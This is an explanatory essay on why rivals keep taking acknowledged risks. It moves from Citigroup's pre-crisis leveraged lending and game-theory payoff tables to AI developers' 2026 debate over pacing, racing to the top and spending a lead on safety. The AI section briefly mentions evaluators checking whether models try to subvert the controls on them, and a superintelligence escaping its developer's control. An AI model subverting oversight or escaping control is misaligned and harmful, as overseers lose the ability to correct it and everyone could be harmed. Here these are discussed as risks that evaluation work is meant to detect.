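# Why rivals carry on with risks they acknowledge: banks, navies and AI developers

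## What Charles Prince said, and the problem it describes

Firms and governments sometimes carry on with activities they call dangerous, saying that rivals would gain if they stopped. Bankers gave this explanation for loans they made before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, and governments gave it for the battleships they built before the First World War. AI developers give it today, and the calls in September 2026 to slow the technology have made the matter urgent. The explanation is sometimes true, because an actor that stopped alone would lose a great deal and prevent nothing, but it is sometimes an excuse for a profitable choice.

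Charles Prince, who ran the American bank Citigroup from October 2003 to November 2007, gave the best-known version of it.

### The remark and its setting

In an interview with the Financial Times in Japan in July 2007, Prince denied that Citigroup, one of the largest lenders for company takeovers, had begun to retreat from the business. "When the music stops, in terms of liquidity, things will be complicated," he said, in the passage that Time reprinted. Liquidity here means the ready supply of money from investors willing to buy the loans that banks arranged. But until the music stopped, he added, "you've got to get up and dance", and Citigroup was still dancing. People who quote the remark often drop the sentence about liquidity, even though in it he admitted that the boom would end badly for some people.

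Prince was talking about leveraged loans. A leveraged loan goes to a company that already carries heavy debt, often to pay for its own takeover. The firms taking over these companies were mostly private equity firms, which buy companies largely with borrowed money. A bank such as Citigroup would arrange the loan, earn a fee, and sell most of the debt to other banks and investors. *Private equity and leveraged finance markets*, a study by a committee of central banks (the CGFS), found that the stock of such loans and of high-yield bonds, which riskier companies sell to investors, tripled between 1999 and 2007.

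As the market grew, the terms got worse for lenders. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the causes of the crisis, described two changes in its final report. "Covenant-lite" loans freed the borrower from the usual promises to limit other debts and keep a minimum amount of cash. "Payment-in-kind" loans let the borrower put off paying interest by issuing more debt. Interest rates on the loans fell at the same time, so lenders took more risk for lower returns.

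Prince was talking about lending for corporate takeovers, not subprime mortgages, the home loans to borrowers with weak credit that most people associate with the crisis. He mentioned subprime in the interview only to say that there was too much liquidity for its troubles to disrupt the takeover business. He was proved wrong almost at once. Two weeks later the big banks gave up trying to sell about $20 billion of debt for the takeovers of Chrysler and Alliance Boots, according to the newspaper column in Naked Capitalism's *Financial Times on the State of LBO Finance* (2007). Citigroup wrote down $1.4 billion on buyout loans that autumn, as Calculated Risk (2007) reported, and Prince had left the bank by the end of the year.

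### What he told the commission

On 17 March 2010, a lawyer for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission questioned Prince, who was obliged to answer truthfully. The transcript, *Interview of Charles O. Prince* (2010), contains the fullest account of what he meant. The lawyer slightly misquoted the remark as "we have got to get up and dance", where the newspaper had printed "you've got to". The printed version is more interesting because it states a rule for any bank in Citigroup's position.

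Prince accepted the rule. He told the lawyer it was "impossible for any individual institution to simply say" that it would no longer make such loans, and he still thought so in 2010. The banks could not have agreed among themselves to stop, either. He said that if he had telephoned his counterparts to propose it, smart lawyers would have warned him that he was going to jail. Competition law forbids rivals to fix the terms on which they do business, even when those terms are reckless.

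Henry Paulson, then the US Treasury secretary, recalled in his memoirs a dinner for Wall Street chief executives at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York on 26 June 2007, at which Prince asked whether regulators could order the banks not to take all these risks. Prince confirmed asking the question but could not confirm the date. He had argued that the banks could not act alone and the law prohibited them from acting as a group, so regulators "ought to consider directing us to tighten up."

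When Prince repeated this story in public in April 2010, Naked Capitalism asked to see the evidence for it. That was reasonable, since a disgraced executive has a motive to remember having asked for rules. Paulson's recollection is fairly good evidence, because he was also in the room and he places the request about two weeks before the interview in Japan and well before Citigroup's losses. His recollection does not show that Prince pressed the point afterwards.

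When the commission's lawyer asked Prince about the remark, he said only that there were "a number of reasons" why Citigroup could not stop alone. He was more specific at the public hearing on 8 April, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Naked Capitalism. He said Citigroup could have lost market share or key employees, and that a chief executive could not tell bankers the firm was sitting out the boom "and expect to have any people left". Bill Thomas, the commission's vice-chairman, compared him to a lemming. In the commission's final report, Prince said that no bank could credibly back away from the business by itself. These are all predictions about a step Citigroup never took, and Prince had an interest in making them sound certain.

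### Four marks of the pattern

Prince's situation has four features that recur in other fields. The actor acknowledges the risk, gains by continuing, would be worse off if it stopped while its rivals continued, and bears only part of the harm or bears it later.

People can see a danger in general and still badly misjudge its size, and Prince's acknowledgement was incomplete in this way. He knew that the loan terms were poor for the lender and that the boom would end. Yet minutes used at a hearing of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) show that supervisors at the New York Fed judged in 2007 that Citigroup's senior management "did not fully appreciate the market risk of the leverage loan pipeline", the stock of loans that the bank had taken on and not yet sold.

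Prince told the commission that the first half of 2007 had been the best six months in the company's 200-year history.

Fannie Mae, a company that the US government had sponsored to buy mortgages from lenders, is an unusually well-documented case of a company weighing what it would lose by stopping alone. Thomas Lund, who ran its single-family home loan business, told colleagues that it could "stay the course" or "meet the market where the market is". Staying the course would protect its capital and the quality of its loans, but it would also mean lower revenue, a shrinking market share and weaker ties to its main customers. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the board chose to stay the course for the time being, but the company's purchases of riskier loans rose anyway. Executives also had their own jobs to consider. Foley (2010) pointed out in *The bankers who couldn't stop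 dancing* that investors compare the banks' results every quarter, and that a chief executive who falls behind may lose the job.

A bank that sells its loans passes most of the risk to the buyers, and it collects its fees at the start, while losses arrive years later, if at all. Time's columnist thought this made Prince's choice sensible, because nobody could know when the music would stop and a bank that left early might give up two or three years of fees. Yves Smith, a blogger whom the column quoted in reply, thought Prince was too confident that he could get out in time, since every bank planned to stay as late as it could and conditions might change faster than he expected. When investors stopped buying in the summer of 2007, the unsold loans ended up on the banks' own books.

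The pattern differs from not knowing about a risk, though Citigroup also provides an example of that. Prince and Robert Rubin, a senior figure on the bank's board, said they learned of the bank's huge holdings of mortgage securities only in September 2007, according to ABC News (2010). In testimony quoted by HousingWire, Prince told the commission that even if someone had told him earlier that the bank held $40 billion of top-rated securities, it would not have caught his attention. If his account is true, fear of rivals cannot explain why he left those holdings alone, and better information might have been enough to make him act.

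The problem also differs from recklessness without rivals. The only ferry company on an island route might carry too few lifeboats to save money, but it would not lose passengers to a competitor if it bought more. An inspector or a lawsuit aimed at that one company could fix this, and the company could not claim that competition left it no choice.

### Why the remedy depends on the payoffs

Economists describe Prince's predicament as a collective action problem, in which each actor makes the best choice for itself and all end up worse off than if they had chosen jointly. The term covers situations that call for quite different remedies, as the tables below illustrate with two banks. Each bank can either hold back, by refusing to lend on loose terms, or continue. The first number in each cell is Bank A's payoff and the second is Bank B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

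In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both stopped than if both continued. The name comes from a story about two arrested suspects, each of whom can get a lighter sentence by informing on the other.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Bank B holds back | Bank B continues |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Bank A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

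If Bank B holds back, Bank A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by holding back. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by holding back. Continuing is better for A by one point in both cases, and B reasons the same way, so both continue and get 1 when they could have had 3 by holding back. Trust does not help, because A would do better by continuing even if it were sure that B would hold back.

A binding rule that changes the payoffs does help. A fine of 2 for continuing would cut the 4 to 2 and the 1 to minus 1, and each bank would then do better by holding back, whatever the other did. But the rule has to cover both banks. If only Bank A faces the fine, A holds back and gets 0, while B continues and gets 4.

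Regulators know this difficulty well. Susan Bies, a former governor of the Federal Reserve, told the commission of a worry that stricter mortgage standards for the banks the Fed regulated would favour lenders it did not regulate. The difficulty also arose in leveraged lending. In 2013, six years after Prince's request, the three main federal bank regulators (the OCC, Federal Reserve Board and FDIC) issued guidance on such loans for the institutions they supervised. A lending specialist in SFNet's *What a Lender Needs to Know*, who thought the guidance too strict, said that deals with higher leverage still went ahead in private credit, meaning loans from funds outside the banking system.

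Now change one number. Suppose that the bank which continues while the other holds back gets 2 instead of 4.

| Assurance game | Bank B holds back | Bank B continues |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Bank A continues | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if it is sure the other will, and to continue if it is not. A now does better by holding back if B does (3 rather than 2), but still does better by continuing if B continues (1 rather than 0). The good outcome, where both hold back, and the bad one, where both continue, are both stable. Which one the banks reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

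Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back. Holding back is then worth 3*p* to A on average, and continuing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one half. (In the prisoner's dilemma, the corresponding values are 3*p* and 3*p* + 1, so continuing is better whatever the value of *p*.) Here, mutual confidence can lead both actors to hold back without a fine. Open books or a public commitment might create that confidence, as might a conditional pause, in which one actor halts but resumes if rivals do not follow within a stated time or on stated terms.

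It is hard to say which table fits the banks of 2007. If one bank lending on loose terms could have won all the business and sold the loans on, the banks were in a prisoner's dilemma. But the largest takeover loans needed several banks at once. Citigroup and at least five others lent together for the purchase of First Data, a payments company, and a bank whose partners had withdrawn might not have wanted such a loan on its own. That looks more like an assurance game, in which the ban on talking to competitors did particular damage because talking is the easiest way to build confidence. An order from the regulators would have worked in either game, so Prince's request made sense.

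Both tables describe a decision made only once. Rivals who face each other year after year can sometimes escape even a prisoner's dilemma without a rule, because each can threaten to resume the risky activity if the other does. This works only if each can see what the other is doing and cares enough about later rounds.

States face a further difficulty, which political scientists call the security dilemma: one state's defensive preparations make another less safe and so provoke a response. A government may order warships to protect its coast and trade. Its neighbour cannot see the intention, only ships that could also blockade a port, so it orders more of its own. Fear alone can drive this, even if neither government wants a war or expects a profit. Each new ship makes it harder to build the confidence that an assurance game requires.

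People hold four main views on what an actor caught in this pattern should do. Prince thought that only a rule for everyone can stop the race. Others think careful actors should stay in and lead, so that less careful ones do not set the standard. A third group thinks falling behind a hostile state is more dangerous than the activity itself. A fourth rejects the premise that an actor cannot stop alone, and argues that it should do so.

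## The view that only a rule for everyone can stop the race

Prince's request that regulators order all the banks to tighten up rests on an argument that economists had worked out long before 2007. People who hold this view accept that an actor may see the danger clearly and sincerely want to stop, but they think stopping alone would harm it greatly and barely reduce the danger. They therefore think the sensible course is to ask for a rule that binds everyone, and to carry on until it comes.

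### Hockey helmets

In 1969 Teddy Green, an ice hockey player with the Boston Bruins, suffered a brain injury when he was hit with a stick. Most players didn't wear helmets at the time, and most still didn't afterwards. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), in which the economist Thomas Schelling developed a theory to explain such choices, quotes a player who told Newsweek that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't "because the other guys don't". If the league made them do it, the player added, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind." A column in the Taipei Times (2005) said that players almost always favour a helmet rule in secret ballots. The 1973 paper mentions no ballot, but the player's remark also suggests that players would accept a rule.

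After seeing Green, Don Awrey told Newsweek that he would wear a helmet whatever anybody said. But Schelling noted that Boston television viewers knew Awrey was not wearing one.

Many hockey players believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, and some feared ridicule. A rule removes the disadvantage, since opponents have to wear one too, and it also removes the ridicule. Schelling observed that a man who chooses to wear a helmet may look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. Similarly, a rule might help a bank turn down a risky loan without its bankers seeming timid.

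Schelling then extended the prisoner's dilemma from two players to many. He used *k* for the size of the smallest group whose members would be better off holding back together than if nobody held back, even if everyone else carried on. The members would still resent the outsiders, who would do even better. An agreement has to cover everyone to be worth signing only when *k* equals the whole population; otherwise, a group of at least *k* is enough.

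### Why good intentions may not change the outcome

If a chief executive stops anyway, the board may replace him with someone who will carry on, or customers and staff may leave for a firm that never stopped. Either way, he loses the position in which his caution could have made a difference. This is the selection argument, which holds that good intentions change who competes but don't end the dangerous activity. Prince's fear of having no bankers left was a version of this argument.

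Selection can make a market riskier even if nobody in it becomes more reckless. A hypothetical market has ten lenders of equal size, nine careful and one lax. The careful ones grow by 5 percent a year and the lax one by 30 percent. After ten years, the lax lender's share has risen from a tenth of the market to nearly half, though no lender has changed its standards.

These numbers are invented, and they leave out the losses. If the lax lender's loans go bad in the fourth year, it may fail and the careful lenders may pick up its customers. So the argument is strongest where the harm arrives late or falls on somebody else, and where there are many competitors. One bank in fifty can leave with little effect, but when one of three or four leaders stops, the race may also lose its money and, unless rivals hire them, its skilled people.

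### AI developers and the reply that they are free to stop

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, published an essay calling for "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Within a day, leaders at its main American rivals, OpenAI, Google and xAI, had agreed with him, but they kept building. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin said the companies seemed to see a prisoner's dilemma, in which none would slow down without some assurance that the others would not take advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and falling behind would have made them less attractive to investors.

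Martin also described a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if a technology can be invented, somebody eventually will invent it. This belief is close to the selection argument, but it implies that even a rule for everyone can only delay the technology. Martin accepted this. He thought an indefinite pause was impractical and saw pacing as a way to slow development somewhat while people worked out the safeguards.

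The developers wanted governments to bind their rivals, including those in China. According to *Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (2026), the White House science adviser answered that they were free to stop if they believed their products were dangerous. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) reported that President Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China.

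The adviser's reply is true, but the hockey players were free to wear helmets too, and most did not. The adviser also worked for the one government that could have imposed a rule on all the American developers. Still, the reply is a fair answer to anyone who says stopping is impossible when they mean it would be expensive.

Developers face a harder problem than hockey players deciding whether to wear helmets. A player who wears a helmet protects his own head even if nobody else wears one, and a bank that refuses to lend on loose terms at least keeps those loans off its own books. A developer that stops alone bears the full disadvantage of stopping but gets only part of the safety, because it is still exposed to whatever its rivals build.

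### Do firms that ask for rules want them?

Before 2008 many American mortgage lenders paid to defeat rules that would also have bound their rivals. If competition were all that kept firms in a dangerous business, they ought to welcome such rules. *A Fistful of Dollars* (Igan, Mishra and Tressel, 2011) studies how those lenders handled their own loans at the time.

American law requires companies to report how much they spend on lobbying and which issues they lobby on. The three economists, who worked at the International Monetary Fund, matched these reports to the lending records of almost 9,000 mortgage lenders in 378 metropolitan areas. They separated lobbying on mortgage rules and on securitisation, the packaging of loans for sale to investors, from lobbying on other issues. The lenders they matched spent roughly half a billion dollars on this lobbying between 1999 and 2006.

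Lenders that lobbied on these issues made larger loans relative to their borrowers' incomes. The average loan-to-income ratio in the sample was 1.97. The lobbying lenders' ratio was higher by about 0.15, or 8 percent of the average, after the economists adjusted for differences such as the lender's size, the borrowers' incomes, the area and the year. Lobbying on unrelated financial matters was not associated with higher ratios. Lenders that lobbied on these issues also increased their lending faster. In areas where their lending had grown faster than their competitors', more borrowers had fallen behind on their payments by 2008. A one-standard-deviation difference in this relative growth was associated with a delinquency rate almost 1.5 percentage points higher.

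Igan and colleagues cautioned that this does not prove lobbying caused the risky lending, since lenders inclined to take risks may lobby more. They also reported that 93 percent of the bills to tighten regulation between 1999 and 2006 never became law, but this is weak evidence of the lobbyists' power because most bills in Congress fail.

In the first half of 2002, Citigroup spent $3 million on lobbying over mortgage and securities issues, including a campaign against a bill to restrict predatory lending, meaning loans on abusive terms. This shows that Citigroup did not welcome every rule that would also bind its rivals. It does not show that Prince was insincere in 2007, because the lobbying took place before he ran the bank and did not concern takeover loans.

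Schelling's model helps explain why. He assumed that all the players faced the same payoffs, so a rule that helped one helped all. But lenders differ, and one that is unusually good at selling on its loans may gain from the race and lose from a truce. When individual states passed their own laws against predatory lending, the lenders that lobbied most in Washington cut their loan-to-income ratios more than the others did. Igan and colleagues inferred that the laws had constrained them more. The finding supports the claim that rules can change behaviour, and suggests that the firms whose behaviour a rule would change most have the strongest reason to fight it.

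Critics also accuse AI developers of asking for rules that protect their own position. They fear regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the regulation meant to restrain it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argued that Amodei had consistently called for regulation, but only of a kind that would give Anthropic an advantage, such as making its existing testing practices compulsory for everyone. Karpf believed Amodei's concern was genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares. EconoTimes, in an article from The Conversation, added that costly safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller and Chinese competitors from catching up, and that a voluntary slowdown could put off stricter laws.

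Schelling pointed out in a footnote that the people organising collective restraint might be "conspirators organizing a monopoly", whose success would harm everyone else.

The charge is hard to test on the evidence Karpf gave. A company that sincerely thought a practice necessary and a company seeking an advantage would both adopt the practice and then ask for it to become law. A developer would give better evidence of sincerity by supporting a rule that restricted it as much as its rivals and letting somebody it did not pay enforce it. Karpf's own example also supports outside enforcement. Amodei had proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and cited bank supervisors as a precedent, and Karpf replied that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires them.

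### What happened when regulators restricted leveraged loans

The 2013 guidance on leveraged loans gave the banks something like the order Prince had wanted. Regulators warned that debt above six times a company's yearly earnings (before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) "raises concerns for most industries", and they generally expected a borrower to be able to repay all its senior secured debt, or half its total debt, within five to seven years. The guidance covered the kind of loan Prince had been talking about, because a bank that ignored these limits risked criticism from its examiners even if it meant to sell the loan at once, according to the law firm White & Case's *Comptroller of the Currency and FDIC withdraw from Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance*.

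Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, found that the rule mainly changed the behaviour of large, closely supervised banks, and only after supervisors had clarified what they wanted. But leveraged lending then moved to nonbanks such as private credit funds. This is the selection argument applied to a whole market, because the rule changed who made the loans.

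Kim and colleagues did not find that the nonbanks lent on laxer terms than the banks had, so the outcome was better in this respect than that argument would predict. It was worse in that the nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to pay for their growing business. Some of the risk that supervisors had pushed out of the banks may have come back as loans to the banks' competitors.

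The guidance was also legally weak. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that the guidance was a rule that the regulators should have submitted to Congress. They never did, and in 2018 they acknowledged that supervisory guidance in general does not have the force of law. Hill (2025) reported in *OCC, FDIC Scrap Obama-Era Leveraged Lending Guidance* that banks complained the guidance made it harder for them to compete with nonbank rivals.

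On 5 December 2025 two of the three regulators withdrew the guidance. They said in a joint statement (OCC, 2025) that it had been too restrictive and had pushed the lending "outside of the regulatory perimeter". The Federal Reserve had not joined them when White & Case described the decision that month. Each bank was told to define leveraged loans and decide how much risk to take for itself. This returned the matter to the banks' own judgement, which Prince had said in 2010 was not enough to let any of them hold back.

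Someone who holds this section's view would have drawn the opposite lesson and extended the limits to the other lenders. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, has defended strict rules for banks, arguing that they also curb risks among nonbanks (Campbell, 2026, *Fed's Barr*). This is plausible where nonbanks depend on banks for money, and a Boston Fed report found that bank lending to private credit had grown over the past decade (Volkova, 2026, *Study shows growing bank entanglement with private credit*). It is still unclear whether the move to private lenders has made the financial system safer. Lisa Cook, another Fed governor, said in October 2026 that private credit did not seem to pose additional risks for the moment but that regulators needed more information about it (Volkova, 2026, *Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit*).

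### Whom the rule has to bind

A rule can work without covering everyone. How many people it can leave out depends on the activity. Schelling gave the example of a harbour that clogs when more than 40 ships use it at once. If 100 owners have one ship each, 90 of them can agree to operate only a third of the time. That puts 30 of their ships in the harbour at once, and the 10 owners who refused bring the total to 40, so the agreement is worthwhile. With 120 owners, everyone has to join, because a third of 120 is already 40.

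Newcomers can therefore ruin an agreement that used to work. Schelling thought whaling was especially vulnerable, because if enough vessels hunt without limit, the whalers who hold back gain nothing by it, however many there are. Leveraged lending had a similar weakness, since lenders outside the regulators' authority could make the same loans.

Far fewer companies can build the most advanced AI, and they all need scarce chips and very large data centres, which EconoTimes considered the real source of governments' leverage. The American government could bind every developer on its territory, which would reassure a company that feared only its domestic rivals. But it could not legislate for developers in China, and Trump gave China as his reason for refusing. Prince had a regulator to ask, but no authority can order both the American and Chinese governments to slow down.

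## The view that careful actors should stay in and lead

If nobody can order every rival to stop, others may build a dangerous technology even if one company refuses. Some people conclude that the most careful company should stay in the race, preferably at the front. Amodei says that Anthropic makes AI safer by building it, which is a stronger claim than Prince made for Citigroup. Prince said that the bank could not leave the market for takeover loans, but he never said the loans were safer because Citigroup made them.

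A careful leader might reduce the risk by getting its rivals to behave better, which is Amodei's main argument. It might also reach the most dangerous stage first and use its head start to make the technology safe, as the blogger Scott Alexander has proposed.

### The race to the top

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that soon after he joined the field in 2014, he faced the question of whether anyone should work on AI at all. He decided that the danger depended on how developers built and tested their systems, and was not a fixed probability. He reasoned that if several companies could build powerful AI anyway, a company that made good choices might lower the risk from everyone's models. He calls this a "race to the top".

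When Anthropic adopts a safer practice and becomes known for it, some people take jobs there because of it. Amodei asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals copy the practice to avoid losing staff or business. They can also adopt safety techniques directly once Anthropic publishes them, and its published risk analyses help the public judge the whole industry.

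On this view, competition helps careful firms, because a developer that neglects safety loses engineers. This is the opposite of the selection argument, in which competition drives careful firms out. But competition can only spread safety practices that recruits or customers notice and that rivals can adopt without giving up too much. A rival might let in outside inspectors to please recruits, but it would probably not halt training for a year.

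Amodei relies on his own recollection and names neither the practices nor the rivals. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, liked the idea but warned that rivals may get a false impression of what recruits care about, because candidates who want to work at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it is known for. He thought the effects were usually good anyway.

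### Plan C and how to spend a lead

The race to the top is gradual, and a developer might come close to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) before anyone knows how to make it safe. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), an essay that mainly opposes asking companies to stop alone, describes a plan for this situation. Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a global pause, hopefully lasting decades, and Plan C is his fallback if the world fails to get one.

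Under Plan C, the companies that take alignment seriously pause together for a period equal to their joint lead over the nearest company that does not. (Alignment means making AI systems reliably pursue the aims that people intend.) They "burn the lead" on alignment research, then release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned, just before another company would release one first.

The pause comes late on purpose, so that the companies can do their research with systems just short of superintelligence. Alexander calls the plan dangerous, but finds it hard to think of a better one if nobody can get a global pause in time. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) disputes much of the essay but agrees that a global pause probably won't happen and that many of the good outcomes would come through Plan C.

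Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the careful companies reach the brink eight months before their nearest racing rival, which carries on at its usual speed.

| Length of pause | Time gained for safety work before the rival arrives | Position when the pause ends |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 8 months ahead |
| 6 months | 6 months | 2 months ahead |
| 10 months | 8 months | 2 months behind |

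A six-month pause uses up three-quarters of the eight-month lead. The remaining two months are a margin for error, which the companies may need because they can only estimate how far behind the rival is. If the true lead were five months, the rival would reach the brink a month before the pause ended.

A ten-month pause is two months longer than the lead. The rival reaches the brink of superintelligence after eight months and can release its own system then, so anything the careful companies learn in the last two months comes too late to shape the first one. Pausing for ten months makes sense only if the rival stops too or something else slows it down.

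The length of the lead also depends on who joins the pause. Suppose Company A is one month ahead of Company B, and B is eight months ahead of Company C. If A pauses alone, B catches up in a month, but if B joins, they have about eight months before C reaches the level at which B stopped. Persuading B to join therefore gains A about seven months without anyone having to build faster. This matters for Anthropic. In the pseudonymous critique *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) argued that the company would probably end up with less than a month of lead to give up.

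A pause may also set a developer back by less than its length suggests, if much of the work continues. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic said it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that delaying a training run for six weeks while research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought this slightly too low. Such a pause uses up little of the lead but also gains little time.

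Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also doubts that any available lead is long enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI helps with the safety research, and that the American lead over China is far shorter than that. If he is right, six months and ten months are both far too short. But the six-month pause might be enough if near-superintelligent systems could help researchers solve the main problems in that time. Nobody knows how long this work would take, and Plan C depends heavily on it.

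### Leading speeds up the field

Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A leader shows rivals what is possible and gives them a reason to hurry. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported that competition to build more powerful models had contributed to AI's recent leaps.

If the leader's example brings its rivals to the brink a year sooner, an eight-month pause under Plan C gives the world eight months of careful work on very advanced systems, but governments and researchers lose twelve months in which they could have prepared. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much more researchers can learn from the advanced systems than from weaker ones.

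Amodei answers that a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, and he thinks Anthropic's record supports this. But he adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not leading. Mowshowitz responded to this point by noting that Anthropic could influence its rivals from second place or from a tie for first. Amodei's argument therefore supports taking part more strongly than it supports being ahead.

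Plan C does need a lead. Amodei denies that the race to the top is a rush to build safe AI before someone else builds a dangerous version, so he seems to reject that kind of plan. But CA23 inferred from Anthropic's behaviour that the company is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and plans to pause there.

### Every rival can say the same about itself

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that Plan C works like open racing. He compared it with a much more domineering plan from an American technology entrepreneur. He called Alexander's version thoughtful and reluctant, but wrote that both plans rest on the argument that powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, and we should therefore build it before the bad guys do.

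Buterin drew on a distinction from Alexander's own earlier writing. An asymmetric weapon, such as honest argument under good conditions, works better for people who are in the right, while a symmetric weapon, such as violence, works equally well for anyone. Reaching powerful AI first looks like a symmetric weapon, because it helps whoever gets there. He also thought that in an ordinary conflict both sides may have equally good grounds for believing they are right.

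Three developers might each consider themselves the careful one, and each might try to widen its lead now, intending to pause later. Each can see the others' increasingly powerful models but not their intentions, so each finds a new reason to hurry. This is the security dilemma again, except that all three may sincerely plan to stop.

Alexander's reply appears in Pace (2026), *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. He said his first choice was still a pause that everyone agreed to, and his second a pause among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepted that they might fail to arrange one. He rejected the idea that the better side should surrender if bargaining fails. He wrote that war is evil but that he would not ask Ukraine to give up. Pace preferred the analogy of citizens who raise a militia to overthrow the Mexican government before the drug cartels can, promising to restore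 democracy afterwards. He asked whether the government, if it had already foiled the cartels, should reward the militia or arrest its members too.

Alexander's comparison with Ukraine is convincing only if the careful company's system is much less dangerous than its rival's. Ukraine's defence does not threaten to destroy Ukraine's allies, but a careful company's superintelligence might escape its control and harm everyone.

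Buterin's objection leaves open the possibility that one developer is more careful than the rest, but that developer's own word is poor evidence, since the others would say the same. A developer would be easier to believe if it announced in advance what would make it pause, and let outsiders check.

### Too low a standard, or a lead spent on revenue

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's "top" is still "woefully inadequate". He accepts that safeguards deal with most of the problems of today's systems, but he doubts that such careful work will be enough for superintelligence. If he is right, a company that raises its rivals to its own standard while speeding everyone up does more harm than good. Rivals that copy Anthropic may reach its standard, but copying gives them little reason to exceed it.

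Amodei believes developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and says Anthropic would stop if it believed it could not build AI safely. Anthropic would make that judgment itself, although its business depends on the answer.

A company may also have a high standard and still fail to use its lead for safety. A developer with the best model can instead sell it or use it to build the next one. Alexander recognised this problem, and wrote that Plan C requires making sure companies really do use their lead for safety. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised Anthropic for signing deals for $500 billion of computing power and spending heavily on speeding up its own AI research, as Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin also pointed out that the company had dropped an earlier commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could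 not give enough assurance about the risks.

Amodei replied that the deals and the research spending were ordinary business from before his call for pacing. He said that Anthropic's sacrifices for safety far outweighed Calvin's list, and that many of the things Calvin criticised followed from the need to be at the frontier. Those sacrifices count in Anthropic's favour, but Plan C would require a much larger one. The company would have to hold back its best model for months, when that model was worth the most and the company was still paying for computing power.

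### What would show that the strategy works

If the race to the top works, rivals should have copied practices that they would not otherwise have adopted. Similar practices are fairly easy to find, but it is much harder to show that one company's example caused them, because rivals may be responding to the same scare or to a government.

The best recent example involves embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's work. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then promised the same. He did so on 12 September, the day the big developers publicly backed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. By mid-October Anthropic had begun giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests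 AI models and will publish its results, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one agreement, which places six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether its models try to subvert the controls on them. OpenAI limits what the six can see but lets them explain those limits in public. Mowshowitz was pleased that OpenAI had done this without being forced to, but judged that it fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

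The order of events fits Amodei's account. But OpenAI presented the agreements as a way to keep its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and did not mention Altman's pledge. In the accord, companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI had also worked with Apollo before. It might have done something similar without Anthropic's example, though Amodei's September essay may have helped bring about the accord.

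It is also unclear whether Amodei's November essay influenced OpenAI. OpenAI proposed two safety principles for the whole industry a few hours after he published it, but was evidently doing some of the work he called for already. InfoQ noted that OpenAI had published a new safety framework on 18 November, and that Anthropic credited OpenAI with assessing the risks of internal training and deployment since the summer.

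Anthropic has wanted others to copy its rules since at least September 2023, when it released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2026) says that governance of such risks should be "exportable". CA23, who considers the company's strategy deeply flawed, grants that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. This concession from a critic is useful, but it is still a judgement about what would have happened otherwise.

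Copying a practice may also change little. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that evaluators may not achieve much if they lack access or resources, or if developers give their findings little weight. Amodei's view would have much stronger support if a rival brought in evaluators to compete with Anthropic for staff and then delayed a profitable model because those evaluators objected.

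## The view that falling behind a hostile state is the greater danger

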